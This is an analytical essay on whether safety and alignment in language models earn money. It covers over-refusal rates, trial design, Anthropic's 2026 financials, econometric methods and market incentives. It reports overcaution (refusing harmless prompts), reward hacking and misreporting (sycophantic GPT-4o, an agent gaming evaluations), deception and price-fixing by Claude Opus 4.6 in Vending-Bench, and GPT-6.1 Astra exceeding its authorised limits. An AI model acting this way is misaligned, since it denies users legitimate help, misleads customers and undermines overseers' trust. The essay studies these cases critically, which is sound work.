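Over-refusal, or declining legitimate requests, makes a model less useful, but general tests usually miss it because they rarely include questions that sound sensitive. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures it as the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, either openly or indirectly, such as by politely avoiding the question.

The rate depends heavily on the prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models and found the older over-refusal benchmarks close to saturated, meaning the models refused few of the prompts. But in the comparison by Yoon and colleagues, the aligned Gemma refused 1% of the English requests from one benchmark and 22% of those from its harder version. Jordan separately logged refusals that came from a classifier the provider runs alongside the model. Both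 kinds of refusal are a business cost to the operator, although retraining the model would fix only those that come from the model itself.

Refusals also depended on the language of the request. The aligned Gemma refused 53% of the harder requests in Vietnamese, while the version without refusals refused none in either language. If the insurer tested its agent only in English, it could miss most of the refusals that customers using other languages would get.

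But refusals explain only part of the difference in helpfulness. On the two easier sets of requests, the aligned and altered versions often refused at similar rates, but the judge still had clear preferences between their answers. The reason it gave most often was that one answer had more usable or more complete information. An insurer that counted only refusals would miss replies that technically answer a customer's question but leave out the useful part.

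A low refusal rate isn't a sign of quality by itself, because a model that never refuses anything would have a perfect score. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on 141 biology research prompts, therefore includes a separate set of 15 prompts that a model ought to refuse. The insurer could do the same with its own claims:

| | Declines among 500 legitimate claims | Declines among 100 requests it should refuse |
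|---|---|---|
| Weakly aligned version | 2 | 60 |
| Strongly aligned version | 15 | 95 |

In this invented example, the strongly aligned version declines 3% of legitimate claims instead of 0.4%, and misses 5 bad requests instead of 40. Which version earns more depends on how common fraud is and on how much a wrongly declined claim costs compared with a fraudulent one that the agent pays.

### Why versions never match perfectly

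Post-training changes a model's style, skill and refusals together, so a difference in profit between two versions may have nothing to do with their alignment. Suppose the insurer's strongly aligned version also writes shorter, clearer letters. Customers might reply faster as a result, and the insurer would mistake the benefit of clearer writing for a benefit of alignment.

The research on refusals shows how much style can matter. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the extra safety penalty in other languages fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5, so roughly 30% of the gap was connected to length. But longer answers may have been more useful, in which case removing the effect of length could also remove some of what users value.

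It may be possible to change a model's behaviour without changing much else. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that studies of certain models are consistent with post-training altering refusals more easily than knowledge and reasoning. These studies don't show that knowledge and reasoning stay unchanged, so a developer still has to test both.

A developer can narrow the problem by adding a third version that gets as much post-training as the strongly aligned one, but only in style and ordinary tasks. If this version earns no more than the weakly aligned one, better style probably doesn't explain the strongly aligned version's gain. The developer can also compare several pairs made by different methods, as Yoon and colleagues did. Altered models may be damaged, and freshly trained ones may have had less practice, so a result that appears in both is harder to attribute to either problem.

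Outsiders can do little of this work on the most widely sold models, such as GPT and Claude, because only the developer can build a good pair of versions to compare. Yoon and colleagues could study only open-weight models, and even for those they couldn't repeat the original training, because the developers haven't published their safety data.

### Trials with paying customers

Several companies have published randomised trials of language models on live customers, but no developer seems to have published one that varied alignment, kept capability fixed and measured revenue.

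The closest comparison is a trial on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, reported in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026). It compared a search model trained on users' preferences with the version then in use, which had learned from example answers. The new model significantly raised the share of searches that the company counted as valid consumption, a sign that people spent time reading the answers. But the trial measured engagement rather than revenue, and "alignment" here meant giving searchers answers they liked, which can increase reading time without making a model more honest or obedient.

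Trials that measure sales have changed something besides alignment. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) reports a two-week trial on 10% of an online service's traffic. The new model raised the value of goods sold by 5.07% (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 6.9%), but the trial replaced DeepSeek-V3 with a specially trained Qwen3-8B, so both the base model and the training changed. The trial in *PageLLM* raised sales by 0.44%, but it replaced a whole ranking system.

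Some commercial effects are far smaller. In *SERM* (2026), a better model for judging search results raised the share of users who came back within 14 days by 0.0359%. A platform with a huge audience can detect an effect this small and may find it worth having, but the insurer could not detect it.

Another difficulty is that gains measured in successive trials may not combine into a total. In its trials, GitHub changed its models in phases and tested each phase against the model it was using at the time. The researchers declined to multiply the gains together because the phases had different users, lengths and comparison models. A developer that improves alignment with every release would have the same problem. To measure the total gain, it would need to keep an old version running and test the newest one against it directly.

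Developers may have run better trials and kept the results private. They also have reason to avoid such trials, because giving a random half of their customers a model known to be less well behaved would risk complaints and perhaps lawsuits. They could reduce that risk by testing an improvement before releasing it to everyone.

Effects on revenue are also hard to measure because a developer's customers vary so much in size. Suppose 1,000 businesses spend an average of $100,000 a year each, with a standard deviation of $500,000, and better alignment raises spending by 5%. By the formula for the insurer's trial, the developer would need about 157,000 businesses per version to detect the increase. It could reduce that number by using each business's earlier spending to predict its later spending, but even if that removed 90% of the variation, it would need nearly 16,000 per version.

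## Reading revenue, retention and market share

Outsiders can't build matched versions of Claude or GPT with and without safety work, so people who argue that safety attracts customers usually point to sales figures. Their main example is Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-first company and has grown extremely fast. But its growth supports the claim only if Anthropic would have grown more slowly without its safety work, which its accounts can't show.

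### Anthropic's sales

Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express (2026). Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed publicly on October 26, left the third quarter blank. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) suggested that the company probably hadn't finished its quarterly reporting. An amendment on November 2 added the figures, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covers them in detail.

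| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | |
| October to December 2025 | $2.05 billion | 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 131% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

The figures for October to March come from subtracting the reported quarters from the yearly and half-yearly totals, so they are approximate.

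Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq two days later. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting all the shares it may still have to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

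The five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than 10%. Their combined share was about 36% in the first quarter and 21% in the third, based on figures in The Indian Express (2026). Five customers' decisions therefore determined about $1.7 billion of first-quarter revenue. If one of them had left to build its own model, revenue would have dropped sharply for a reason unrelated to how Claude behaves.

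Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its terms. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says these customers probably include other AI companies that train their models on Claude's answers. Stricter enforcement would reduce revenue, at least at first, so revenue can fall because a company is behaving better.

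### What a retention figure measures

Customer retention is the share of last year's customers who still pay. Net revenue retention is what last year's customers pay now, divided by what they paid then, so it falls when customers leave and rises when they spend more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%. The software company Snowflake reported about 150% when it went public, according to Protos' *Anthropic outranks most IPOs in history* (2026).

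A net figure that high doesn't mean that customers rarely leave. Suppose a developer had ten customers last year:

| Customers | Paid last year | Pay now |
|---|---|---|
| Six that left | $600 | $0 |
| Three that stayed the same | $300 | $300 |
| One that expanded | $100 | $8,700 |
| Total | $1,000 | $9,000 |

A company can have net revenue retention of 900% while keeping only 40% of its customers. There is no reason to think Anthropic is losing customers at this rate, but the 900% figure wouldn't show it if it were. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) says a median would be more informative than an average. Anthropic's definition includes any customer that paid at least $1 in the same quarter of the previous year, so a company that spent $50 on an experiment and now spends $50,000 raises the average. The definition excludes subscribers to Pro and Max, Anthropic's plans for individuals, and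 Protos points out that outsiders may never learn how many of them cancel.

The figure also mostly repeats the revenue figures. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, and its existing customers were spending about nine times as much.

Growth in spending is weak evidence of satisfaction when customers pay by use. Roughly 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from such customers. Suppose the insurer tried its agent on 1,100 claims a month last year and now uses it for all 10,000 at the same price per claim. The vendor's net revenue retention for this customer is 909%. The insurer may have expanded its use because the agent behaved well, because the agent was skilled, or because the pilot was always scheduled to end in the spring. Spending may also grow because customers buy additional products. Financial Express' *Anthropic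 revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than half of the customers worth at least $100,000 a year used both Anthropic's developer platform and one of its own applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025.

A developer could learn more by checking whether customers leave after something goes wrong. Suppose 400 of its customers had a serious compliance incident this year and 10% of them left within six months, compared with 5% of 400 similar customers who had no incident. About 20 customers probably left because of the incidents. The two groups would have to handle similar amounts of work, because heavy users have more incidents and are also less likely to leave. The developer would also have to separate out the departures caused by honest mistakes.

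### Other explanations for the growth

Coding skill is probably the most popular rival explanation. Versions of Claude released in the six months to September 30 brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. Customers who switch to each new model this quickly seem to want the latest capability, and programmers can check whether the code works. But each new version has also had new alignment training, so the 80% figure can't separate the effect of capability from that of alignment. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

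Price also affects sales, and it can make market share misleading. Yeni Şafak reports that on Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic, whose models cost more, still received nearly two-thirds of the money, so its market share was larger by spending than by traffic. Customers who pay more per word presumably think they get something extra, but that could be capability, alignment or both.

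When a developer has more demand than it can serve, its sales depend on how many chips it can rent. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which cost it significantly more than its multi-year contracts. During such a shortage, better alignment could increase demand without increasing sales, so revenue can hide a benefit of alignment as well as exaggerate one.

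The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through the marketplaces of cloud providers such as Amazon and Google rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. A company that already rents computers from one of these providers can probably add Claude with less paperwork than it would need to take on a new supplier.

The whole market has also grown. If total spending on language models rises from $10 billion to $100 billion and one developer's share rises from 10% to 12%, its revenue grows twelvefold, from $1 billion to $12 billion. With no gain in share, its revenue would still have grown tenfold. Market share by spending is therefore a better outcome to study than revenue, although skill, price, supply and distribution all affect it too.

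### The slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the amount of revenue it added fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to the short-term computing and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

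Lower prices explain little of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that price cuts and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million. If customers had used Claude just as much at the old prices, growth would have been 52% instead of 47%.

Mowshowitz wrote before the amendment, when the best available figures were $16.8 billion and 45%. Besides the loss of ground to OpenAI, he gave more specific reasons on thezvi: users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentioned problems with the data-retention terms for Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and claims that usage is lower in the summer quarter.

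Data retention means storing customers' prompts and the model's answers, and is unrelated to customer retention. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Anthropic stored this data for 30 days when businesses used Fable or its sister model Mythos. Many business customers disliked the rule. In August, OpenAI offered to store nothing, and in November Anthropic began letting businesses keep the data on their own servers.

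A developer that stores no records can't search them for misuse. If that was the reason for the rule, Anthropic lost some sales because of a safety measure. The measure was a contract term, so an analyst who compared revenue only with the model's scores on alignment and capability tests would miss it.

Neither the earlier growth nor the slowdown proves whether safety sells, but the slowdown weakens the simplest version of the claim that it does. Anthropic was known for safety in both quarters, so that reputation can't easily explain why growth was three times as fast in one as in the other. It could still have raised sales in both quarters.

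### Difference-in-differences

Analysts have a standard method for separating the effect of a change from growth that would have happened anyway. Difference-in-differences compares a group that experienced the change with a similar group that didn't:

effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

where T is the average outcome in the group that experienced the change, C is the average in the comparison group, and 1 and 2 mean before and after.

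Suppose a developer releases a better-aligned version of its model to European insurers in July and to American insurers in October. These are their average monthly payments for it:

| | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| European insurers | $8,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| American insurers | $9,600 | $12,000 | $15,000 |

Monthly payments rose by $4,000 among European insurers, who had the new version, and by $3,000 among American insurers, who did not. The formula therefore gives an effect of $1,000 a month. A simple before-and-after comparison in Europe would give an effect of $4,000.

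This relies on the parallel trends assumption, that both groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had received the new version. The spring figures cast doubt on it, because payments rose by $2,000 in Europe and $2,400 in America between March and June. But both groups grew by 25%, so the trends were parallel in percentages. American payments grew by another 25% over the summer, so European payments would probably have reached $12,500 without the new version. That makes the effect $1,500 a month, or 12%.

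The choice between dollars and percentages matters most when sales grow quickly. In a market where some companies' sales more than double in a quarter, the same effect can look positive in one and negative in the other.

The comparison group also has to be unaffected by the change. Suppose two rival developers have 100 customers each, and ten customers leave one for the other after a scandal. The formula gives an effect of 20, because one developer loses ten and the other gains ten, although only ten customers moved. With only two groups, something else that happened in Europe in July, such as a new insurance law, would also look like an effect of the model. A developer could reduce this risk by releasing the new version to many small groups in random order.

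Even in a well-designed comparison of this kind, the $1,500 includes the value of any extra skill in the new version.

### Event studies

An event study in finance measures how much a share price moves on the day of some news, beyond what the rest of the market would explain. The unexplained part is the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

Here R is the share's return that day and Rₘ is the market's return. α and β come from comparing the two returns over a period before the news, often several months. β measures how strongly the share tends to follow the market.

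Suppose an AI company discloses that its agent broke into a customer's records, and its shares fall 6% on a day when the market falls 2%. If α is zero and β is 1.5, the expected fall was 3%, so the abnormal return is −3%. For a company worth $1.1 trillion, that is a $33 billion loss in market value. But if the share's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, a fall of this size is ordinary. A single day's abnormal fall would have to be about 4.9%, or $54 billion, to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

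We can't yet learn much about Anthropic from this method, because the company's shares first traded on November 19, after all the events that would be interesting to study. OpenAI hasn't listed. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day just over $97, up 17% on the offer price, while American indexes were at seven-month lows. By November 23, the day of the news about softer data-retention terms, they were at about $86. Three days of trading are too few to estimate β well enough to tell how much of the fall that news caused.

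Share prices also respond only to surprises. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's expected value in prediction markets fell by only about 4% after the third-quarter figures came out, because people already knew the company had been through a difficult period.

Economists also use "event study" to mean a version of difference-in-differences that estimates the effect separately in each period. In the insurance example, European payments were 83% of American ones in both March and June, and 93% in September. A ratio that stays flat before the change and moves afterwards is much better evidence of an effect than one that was already rising.

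### Three events from 2026

Events outside a company's normal release schedule that change its reputation or products can serve as natural experiments, in which circumstances partly replace random assignment. Three such events in 2026 look promising for studying alignment, but each lacks something a good comparison needs.

| | Anthropic's dispute with the government (February) | Suspension of Claude Fable 5 (June) | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) |
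|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Anthropic refused two military uses of Claude and lost its Pentagon contract | The White House paused the model's deployment | OpenAI dropped a planned October release |
| Possible comparison group | Users outside the United States | Customers who used only Anthropic's other models | Customers of other developers |
| Measured response | Claude's American downloads roughly doubled in two days | Apparently none, apart from quarterly revenue | Apparently none |
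| What else happened | OpenAI's own Pentagon deal, a Super Bowl advertisement and a new import feature | Price cuts and strong rival models soon afterwards | A new Claude Opus model and a 20% cut in Opus prices |

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has the best data. ChatGPT is a poor comparison for Claude here because OpenAI's own Pentagon deal led many people to uninstall it. Subtracting ChatGPT's change from Claude's would double-count people who switched from ChatGPT to Claude, and would mix the reward for Anthropic's refusal with the punishment for OpenAI's deal. Users in other countries would be a somewhat better comparison group, though many of them read the same news.

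The business evidence is harder to interpret. Anthropic's revenue grew by 131% in the quarter when the dispute became public, two months of which had already passed, and by 144% in the next quarter. Customers might have been rewarding the company, but in April Anthropic also announced Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills. Monthly revenue would help show whether growth changed in March, before that announcement.

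Some businesses also had a reason to avoid Anthropic after the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. An analyst with payment records could compare companies that do military work with similar companies that don't, before and after the declaration. If both groups felt the same about the refusal, the difference in how their spending changed would show how much revenue the declaration cost Anthropic among military contractors. The comparison wouldn't show how much revenue the refusal earned, because it cancels any gain common to both groups.

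The government imposed the June suspension, so changes in Anthropic's sales can't have caused it, which makes it more useful than most commercial decisions for measuring what Fable was worth. *AI #173*, Mowshowitz's newsletter from that month, covers it under the heading "White House Pauses AI Deployment". Customers who lost access had to use another model, which differed from Fable in both capability and behaviour. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export*, describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the point at which Anthropic "pulled clearly ahead". If so, much of what customers lost was capability.

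The same post describes Fable and Mythos as one model, with Fable as the public version that has strict safeguards against biological and cyber misuse. Anthropic sold Fable to the public but restricted access to the model's full abilities, so a difference in sales between the two versions would mostly reflect who was allowed to buy. The pair is better evidence that safeguards can make it possible to sell a product at all. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* recalls that Anthropic had called Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly, then released Fable two months later with safeguards.

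OpenAI's decision in September concerned the model's own behaviour, which makes it the most relevant of the three to alignment. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to a Reuters report on an article in The Wall Street Journal. Customers never used the model, so there is no customer response to show whether they would have minded. OpenAI apparently judged that releasing the model would cost it more than holding it back, although fear of regulators or of harm to the public could have led to the same choice.

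The cost of holding a model back could be large. If OpenAI's customers move to new versions as quickly as Anthropic's do, even a few months' delay would take up a good part of a model's commercial life. To estimate the value of alignment from such a delay, an analyst would need to know how much more OpenAI would have earned from the new model and how much of that it recovered with the next one.

### Estimating what buyers would pay

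Economists can also estimate the value of a product's features from what people choose at different prices. A common model of demand for competing products is

ln(sⱼ / s₀) = βcⱼ + γaⱼ − αpⱼ + ξⱼ

where sⱼ is model j's market share, s₀ is the share of possible customers who buy none of the models, cⱼ is capability, aⱼ is alignment and pⱼ is price. ξⱼ is everything else that buyers like about the model. Buyers' willingness to pay for one more unit of alignment is γ/α. If γ is 0.05 for each percentage point of claims without a departure, and α is 0.5 for each dollar per claim, buyers would pay an extra 10 cents a claim for each point.

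The effect of price is hard to estimate because developers charge more for models that people like. If the analyst can't measure what people like, buyers will seem less sensitive to price than they are, so the estimate of α will be too small and the estimate of willingness to pay too large. A price change with an outside cause, such as a jump in the cost of renting chips, would help isolate the effect of price. Anthropic's price reductions are less useful because some came with new versions and others were discounts negotiated with particular customers.

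No published study of demand for language models seems to include a measure of alignment. Vercel's figures cover traffic and spending, and Anthropic's cover revenue, customers and retention. An analyst could add alignment scores from public benchmarks, but those scores may reflect only capability, and too few independent models are on sale to estimate γ precisely.

A discrete-choice experiment can avoid the problem of capability and alignment rising together. In it, people choose repeatedly between invented products whose features and prices the researcher varies at random. Nobody seems to have used one to measure what businesses would pay for a better-behaved model, and Menlo Ventures asked companies in its survey only why they switched. Such an experiment could also separate the effect of a model's conduct from that of its developer's reputation.

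Suppose 400 insurance managers choose between agents that are equally good at settling claims. The researcher varies the number of serious incidents per 10,000 claims, and whether the developer is well known for safety. The table gives the price per claim at which half of the managers would buy:

| | Ordinary developer | Developer known for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nine serious incidents | $1.00 | $1.30 |
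| Three serious incidents | $1.60 | $1.70 |

With an ordinary developer, managers would pay 60 cents more per claim for an agent with the better incident record. For an insurer with 10,000 claims a month, that is $6,000 to avoid six incidents, or $1,000 each. A developer's reputation for safety is worth 30 cents per claim when the agent's record is poor and 10 cents when it is good. In this invented example, managers would pay for that reputation even when they can see that the agent causes three times as many incidents as one with the better record.

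People in experiments often say they would pay more than they really do. The researcher could get more reliable answers by giving managers a real budget and carrying out one of their choices, such as a month's trial of the chosen agent. Hiding the incident record from a randomly chosen group would also help. If those managers would pay much more for the developer with a reputation for safety, they are using reputation in place of evidence, roughly as buyers in the real market have to.

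A statement about safety can also change what buyers think of a model's skill. Stratechery has some sympathy for cynics who see Anthropic's warnings about its own models as marketing. A company that calls a model too dangerous to release also tells customers that it is powerful, so extra sales after the warning may come from a reputation for capability. The researcher should therefore ask managers how skilled they think each agent is, even when the agents are described as equally skilled.

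Outside the laboratory, a delay between a model's behaviour and its disclosure can help separate the effects of conduct from those of reputation. For example, Anthropic did not disclose the first three break-ins by its models during security tests until July 2026. Customers couldn't react before then, so any sudden change in sales after the disclosure would reflect reputation. If a developer instead improves a model's behaviour without announcing it, and customers gradually use the model more than a comparison group that still has the old version, they are responding to what the model does.

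## When misaligned behaviour earns more, and who pays for it

Suppose the insurer's agent tells 200 claimants in one month that a document is missing when they have already sent everything, and 100 of them give up. The insurer saves the $800 it would have paid each claimant who gave up, or $80,000 in all. The agent is misaligned, because the insurer never asked for this and the claimants have a legitimate right to the money. But an analyst who looked only at the insurer's profit would conclude that better alignment loses money.

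Misaligned behaviour can therefore count as a gain or a loss, depending on whether the analyst looks at the finances of the developer, the operator, the users or third parties (people who neither bought nor used the model).

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Tests before the release had suggested that users liked the update.

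OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, scores that determine which answers the training encourages. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also made other changes, each of which looked beneficial by itself. It believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

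Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test of the new version with a small number of users. Such tests measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the results were positive. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it decided to launch because of the positive signals from users. It completed the rollout on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

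Later reporting emphasized commercial motives more. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the new version won the A/B test because users came back more often. Daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of ChatGPT's success. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that the new version was too sycophantic, but managers released it anyway.

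The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. The company had a reason to describe the warning as vague, and some former employees may have had reasons to describe it as clear. In both accounts, the model that behaved worse scored better on the measures closest to revenue.

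The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't measure the effect of the April update, because it was available for only a few days, the version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy, and there is no comparison group.

A/B tests are also poor at detecting rare harms. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose an update gives each of them pleasure worth one cent a week but seriously harms one user in a million. The pleasure is worth $5 million a week in total. If each serious case costs $100,000, the harm to 500 people comes to $50 million. A test on 100,000 users would probably include none of those 500, so it would show only that people were pleased.

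Users' preferences alone don't show whether they benefited. Many missed GPT-4o's friendliness after GPT-5 arrived, and Fortune (2026) describes people trying to recreate the old model on their own computers. An analyst who measured users' gains by their willingness to pay would count all of this attachment as a benefit. The attachment may benefit many people but harm others who come to see the chatbot as a real friend.

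It isn't clear that OpenAI gained from the update either. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any figure for the update's effect on subscriptions.

The commercial pressure continued after the withdrawal. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) asked whether making the chatbot safer would undermine OpenAI's growth. The Decoder reported that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025. GPT-5 had stricter safeguards but wasn't connecting with users emotionally. OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by year's end and had brought back a warmer tone that month.

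### Profit and deception in simulations

Simulated businesses make it easier to observe deception and profit together. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock by email, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and answers complaints. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. Opus promised a customer a refund and then chose not to send it. It also falsely told suppliers that it would buy only from them, to get lower prices. When it competed with other models' machines, it organised price-fixing.

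The extra $2,500 does not measure the value of the deception, because Opus 4.6 was probably also a better planner and negotiator, and one unpaid refund on a snack explains almost none of the gap. To separate the effect of deception from that of capability, Andon Labs would have to run the same model with and without an effective ban on lying. The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so the operator who gave them could hardly accuse it of disobedience, but the customer and the suppliers would still have a complaint.

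El and Zou's 2025 paper *Moloch's Bargain* comes closer to isolating the effect of rewarding success, because it compares models before and after training. The researchers trained small open-weight models to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, election campaigning and social media posts. Other language models played the customers, voters and readers. These are the paper's headline results:

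| Setting | Gain | Rise in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The increases are relative, so even the largest could mean a fairly small number of posts. Deception increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The results show that training for success can produce deception, but not how much of the extra success came from that deception. Part of the training's effect was probably just to make the models more persuasive.

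Simulations also leave out most of what makes deception expensive. A real vending operator that keeps a $3 refund owed to a customer who brings in $1 of profit a week will be worse off within a month if that customer goes elsewhere. A simulated buyer who judges a single sales pitch can't stop coming back, warn friends or sue, and a simulated business that closes after a year can't lose later sales to a bad reputation. These results are therefore better evidence about what models learn to do than about what deception earns. Sales figures from real markets can't fill that gap because too many other factors could explain them.

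### Who pays to prevent ordinary errors

Competition might prevent some misbehaviour, since many errors cost the operator money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much, using a mathematical model in which one developer sells a language model to several competing firms. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The firms are fined and lose reputation when such accidents happen, while the developer pays nothing directly. The model covers ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophes.

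The players act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the developer over an access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

A firm's cost per unit is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with perfect safety training and b sets how expensive the remaining errors are. k is the amount of safety data the firm adds, n is the amount the developer supplies, and β sets how quickly errors fall as data increases. ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data is less useful for a particular firm's work than the firm's own.

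Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last step. Each firm adds data until one more piece would cost as much as it saves, which happens when the total in brackets reaches

k_m = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of a piece of data and A is how much profit the firm loses when its cost per unit rises. If the developer has already supplied part of that total, the firm adds only the rest.

Alignment is worth more to a single firm than to its industry. When an insurer's agent makes fewer errors, the insurer's costs fall and it sells more policies, partly to customers who leave its rivals. The industry's profit therefore rises by the insurer's gain minus what the rivals lose. Because each firm considers only its own gain, competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit.

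Tsoy's formulas show how much more. The table assumes that the insurers' policies are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), that β is 1, and that the developer does little enough for the insurers to keep adding data.

| Insurers' level of safety investment | Two insurers | Ten insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the level that maximises industry profit | 15% higher | Twice as high |
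| Compared with the level that maximises market welfare | 13% lower | 3% higher |

Market welfare is industry profit plus what buyers gain from the product. With two insurers, the same investment is higher than the level that would maximise industry profit but lower than the level that would maximise market welfare, so Tsoy's result doesn't show that firms spend too much on safety overall. More competition can reduce safety. On the same assumptions, each of the ten insurers would reach a safety level about a third lower than each of the two, because it has a smaller business to protect.

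Market welfare also excludes the direct harm that accidents do to customers. Counting this harm can raise the ideal level of safety investment, because training prevents accidents. But it can also lower that level, because safer firms sell more, and each sale carries some harm that training can't remove.

The developer's incentives are usually weaker than the firms'. Suppose that extra safety training would cost the developer $200,000 and save each of ten insurers $30,000. Together the insurers would gain $300,000, so the training is worth doing. But the developer has to spend the money before it negotiates its fees, and if it has half the bargaining power, it recovers only about $150,000, so it doesn't do the training. The insurers would pay more as a group, but each bargains only over its own fee.

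As long as the firms add their own data, a developer that charges a flat subscription invests only φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the ideal amount, where φ is the developer's share of the bargaining power. If φ and ρ are both one half, it invests a quarter of the ideal amount. With ten insurers and the same assumptions as in the table, a developer that charges by the amount of text invests only about a sixth, because such fees discourage the insurers from using the model.

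The developer can also overinvest in safety. Its safety work benefits all its customers, so with enough customers it may do so much that they add none of their own. Rivalry between the customers can then raise what they will pay for safety, and push the developer past the level that maximises industry profit.

In Tsoy's analysis of legal liability, a law that only moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the developer doesn't change anyone's investment or profit, because the developer raises its fees to match. New liability increases investment if safety training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it may reduce investment by making the whole business less profitable.

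These results follow from assumptions rather than data. Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike, that AI doesn't drive any of them out of the market, and that extra safety training doesn't make the model less useful. Other values would change the percentages above, but the reason each side's incentives go wrong is plausible even without those percentages.

### When prices restrain a misaligned agent

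Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether market prices can restrain an agent that wastes its owner's resources. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements but gives his own views. In his model, each firm has a fixed amount of AI capacity, which its agent divides between useful work and a task the owner doesn't want, such as passing evaluations without solving the underlying problem. For the insurer, that task would be making files look finished. The owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity.

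The agent chooses how much capacity to divert so as to maximise

m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

where A is the firm's AI capacity, b is the amount diverted and Π is the firm's profit from the rest. f is the agent's score on the unwanted task, and m is the share of profit that it expects to survive a possible disaster. Each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before, so the agent stops diverting when the next unit would cost more in profit than it adds to the score. This depends on the agent placing some value on the firm's profit.

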